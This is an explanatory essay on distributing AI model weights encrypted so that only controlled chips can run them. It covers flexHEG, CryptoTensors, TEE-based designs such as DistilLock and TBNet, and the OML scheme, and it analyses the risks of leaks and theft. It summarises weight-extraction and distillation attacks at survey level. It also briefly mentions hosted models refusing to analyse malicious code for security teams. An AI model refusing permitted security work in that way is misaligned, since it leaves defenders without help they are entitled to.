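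Releasing a new model this way would remove two of the worst problems. An old accelerator or a Mac couldn't run the file without the key, so it wouldn't matter how many uncontrolled machines people owned. Controlled chips also wouldn't have to recognise altered versions, because nobody could alter weights they couldn't read.

### How a locked release would work

FlexHEG's designers call this "controlled deployment". Each device would have a private key that never left its tamper-proof enclosure and a matching public key that anyone could see. The simplest method would be to encrypt the weights once with a random key, then encrypt that key separately with each approved device's public key. Each encrypted key would take about 256 bytes, so the keys for 10,000 devices would add less than 3 megabytes to a model like Kimi K3, which is 1,560 gigabytes. The developer could put the weights on a public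 download site and approve a new customer by sending a small extra file.

The device would decrypt the weights inside the enclosure, and the user would see only the model's answers. The device could refuse to run the model without particular safeguards. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, it could also keep a log that proved which other devices had received the weights.

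Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to do this in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In the first, any flexHEG chip could decrypt the weights, so anyone who owned one could run the model with its safeguards intact. In the second, which they expect to be more common, only chips belonging to the developer's partners or customers could decrypt them. They want these mechanisms on data-centre chips, not personal devices, so someone with a gaming card would still have to use a hosted model.

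The later flexHEG report suggests that one state could give another irrevocable, private access to its best model without letting the other state copy or modify it. That would appeal to any government that watched Anthropic switch off two models for everyone in June 2026. But if someone found a way around the safeguards, the developer couldn't force the other state to install a repair. A key that expired every three months would solve this problem, but it would also let the developer cut the other state off. Better engineering won't settle whether to use permanent or renewable keys, because the choice determines how much each side depends on the other.

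An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), says there must be no technically viable way to bypass the check, even with highly sophisticated tampering. No chip on sale meets that standard. Nvidia's protection for data-centre GPUs is the nearest substitute, but in April 2025 it didn't yet cover jobs that used several GPUs, and the largest models need more than one. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would cover them.

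### Locked files on ordinary machines

Encrypting the file is the easy part. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends a common format for model files so that each table of weights has its own key. A key server can check the user's computer by remote attestation before releasing the master key.

They tested this on models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. Encryption added only 178 kilobytes to the largest file. Loading that model with PyTorch, a popular AI framework, took 95 seconds instead of less than 2, and peak memory use tripled. Most of the delay came from copying data, not from decryption. If loading time grew in proportion to file size, Kimi K3 would take about 40 minutes to load on the same equipment. That would be annoying but tolerable, since it happens only when the model starts.

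The serious weakness is that the decrypted weights end up in the computer's ordinary memory. Zhu and colleagues designed the format to stop people who have the file but no key, not paying customers, who have the key just as the owner of a DVD player does.

Computers can also calculate with weights that stay encrypted throughout, but this is far too slow. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) puts the slowdown at 1,000 to 100,000 times. An answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take between about three hours and twelve days.

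The remaining option, the trusted execution environment (TEE), is slow for a different reason. Most TEEs are in ordinary processors, but AI models run best on GPUs. Mohanty, Kang and colleagues (2025) say in *DistilLock* that language models run about 50 times slower inside a TEE. Some designers therefore keep only a small part of the model in the TEE and run the rest on faster, unprotected hardware.

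DistilLock lets someone train a small model on the answers of a large proprietary one without sending private data to the large model's owner. The owner shuffles the large model's weights into a secret order before delivering them. The user's GPU does most of the work with the shuffled weights, while the TEE keeps the secret order and prepares each input to match. Without that preparation, the large model's output is random and useless for training the small model. In tests, the TEE did less than 1.2% of the calculations.

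Mohanty and colleagues also simulated a thief who copied the shuffled weights and used them as a starting point for a new model. The copy gave the thief no advantage, since the new model was 0.98 times as accurate as one that started from random weights. A model that started from the unshuffled weights was 1.69 times as accurate as the one that started from random weights.

These results are good, but the large models had only 1.5 and 8 billion weights. The design also assumes that nobody can break the TEE, and the prototype uses Intel's SGX, which researchers have broken repeatedly and Intel has dropped from its consumer processors. Disguising the weights may fail too. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports breaking ArrowCloak, a related scheme for protecting models on users' devices.

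*TBNet* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) splits a model into two branches, one on the ordinary processor and one in the TEE. The ordinary branch sends its intermediate results into the TEE, which returns only the final answer. In tests on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap small computer, image-recognition models split this way ran up to 1.22 times faster than models kept entirely in the TEE, and used as little as 41% as much protected memory.

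In one test with ten kinds of image, splitting the model reduced its accuracy only slightly, from 91.3% to 90.7%, while a thief who copied the exposed branch got 69.8%. But a thief who also had all the training data did much better, reaching 65.6% on a harder test where the protected model scored 68.4%.

Gomes cites DistilLock and TBNet as evidence that developers can protect weights on current hardware, without special governance chips. This seems fair for small models. But Kimi K3 has 350 times as many weights as the largest model in the DistilLock tests, and about ten million times as many as a standard version of one of TBNet's image recognisers. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can protect much larger models than either design has handled, but few people have one at home. Anyone who does also has the physical access that the 2025 attacks on attestation required.

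### What users would keep and lose

A locked model would combine some features of an open-weight model with some of a hosted one.

| | Open weights | Locked weights on the user's hardware | Provider's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it run offline? | Yes | Possibly, until a key or licence expires | No |
| Can users keep their data from the developer? | Yes | Yes, in most designs | Usually not |
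| Can users inspect the weights? | Yes | No | No |
| Can users fine-tune it? | Freely | Only as the key holder allows | Only as the provider allows |
| Can the developer end access? | No | Only if keys expire | At any time |
| Can the developer look for misuse? | No | Not without reading private data | Yes |

A hospital's patient records would never leave the building, which is probably what the hospital cares about most. It would also know that nobody could quietly replace the model with a different one, a risk that Cheng and colleagues list among the drawbacks of hosted models. But the hospital would need permission to fine-tune the model on those records, and whoever gave permission would have to decide whether the change was safe.

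Fine-tuning also causes problems for locks built into the weights themselves, which some researchers propose as an extra layer of protection. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) points out that adapting such a model to a new field often breaks the lock, so the developer has to lock the model again and redistribute it.

Researchers would lose the most, because they couldn't examine how the model works or test whether its safeguards survive tampering. Security teams could also suffer if a locked model refused to analyse malicious code, as hosted models did for Hugging Face.

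It would be misleading to call such a release open. Even if anyone can download the model, it isn't open-weight if they can't read the weights. Cheng and colleagues compare their ideal to a compiled program, which people can run without seeing how it works. Photoshop runs on people's own computers in this way, and it isn't considered open. A related paper, *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025), calls the current version of the OML scheme "semi-open access", which is more accurate.

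The current OML scheme doesn't hide the weights. The developer trains the model to give secret replies to secret questions, and companies that host it put down a deposit and agree to report every use. Inspectors then put the secret questions to the public service. If a company leaves 5% of its requests unreported, inspectors who ask 100 questions have a 99.4% chance of catching it. A company that is caught loses its deposit. This could work well against companies, but inspectors can't question a model on someone's private computer.

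### One leak is permanent

Every approved device must be able to decrypt the whole model, so one successful extraction would be enough to make it an ordinary open-weight model. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* says that hardware protections do nothing against misuse once the model has left the trusted platform. As with Blu-ray, the developer could then protect only its next release.

Developers have already lost control of weights they meant to share with only a few people. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models. Neither company had locked its model to particular chips, and a good lock might have prevented both leaks, but they show that a single recipient is enough to make weights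 public.

The record of protected models on phones is also discouraging. In 2021 Zhichuang Sun and three colleagues examined 1,468 mobile apps that contained AI models. They found that 41% of the apps left their models unprotected, and they could extract models from 66% of the rest. A competent attacker could therefore have taken models from about four in five of the apps. Most of the models were small and not especially valuable, so the developers may not have tried very hard to protect them.

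As the formula for a leaked film shows, the chance of a leak depends heavily on how many places hold the keys. Suppose a developer sends its model to 20 guarded data centres, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 2% a year. If the model went to a million homes instead, keeping the risk at 2% would require each home to be 50,000 times less likely to leak the weights than a data centre, even though homes have no guards and their owners may try to steal the weights.

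A frontier model is also a more tempting target than a film. Both can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make, but a film pirate gets something that sells for about $20 a copy. A rival company could use stolen weights to avoid years of research, and a hostile state could use them for hacking. Either might spend millions on an attack that no film pirate could afford.

A film company has to take this risk because customers want to watch films at home, but an AI company can sell a model's answers without letting the weights out of its own data centres.

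Someone could also copy much of a model's ability without extracting its weights, by training another model on its answers. Cheng and colleagues prove that no scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker who has unlimited resources and can ask unlimited questions. They conclude that developers must limit how many answers each user can get. A hosted service can also watch for customers who seem to be collecting answers for training. A developer that promised private, unlimited use on the customer's own hardware would give up both defences.

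A lock that eventually failed might still be worth having. The best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026, so a lock that held for four months would protect much of a new model's commercial value, as Denuvo does for a game. The safety benefit is less certain. If another developer published an equally capable model after four months, people who wanted to misuse one would use that instead. Locks would delay misuse for longer only if most leading developers used them.

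### Who would want it?

No leading developer appears to have publicly released a frontier model in this form by late 2026. Leading developers still either publish readable weights or keep them private. Software from Intel and Microsoft can run encrypted models, but Zhu and colleagues say it works only with particular file formats. They say large organisations rely mostly on private clouds, their own delivery systems and contracts.

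Google has probably come closest to releasing weights that only controlled chips can run. In 2025 it began offering Gemini on servers in customers' own buildings, using Nvidia's confidential computing to protect both the customer's data and the model. These customers are companies and governments bound by contracts, so they are much safer recipients than the general public.

Developers of closed models have some reason to release weights that only controlled chips can run. They could sell to hospitals, banks and foreign governments that won't send data to an outside server. They could also use the customers' chips instead of buying more of their own. But they would face a greater risk of theft and would no longer see how people used the model.

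Companies that publish open weights to sell services around them have much less reason to lock them, because a lock would discourage people from building on them. Customers would also have little reason to accept a lock if they could download a free, unlocked model only a few months behind.

Governments could change these incentives. The abandoned US export rule of January 2025 would have let some foreign data centres run controlled models from 2026 if staff could reach the weights only through a narrow interface that made theft difficult. A similar rule would give developers of closed models a reason to build locked releases for foreign data centres, but it wouldn't persuade developers who now publish open weights to lock them.
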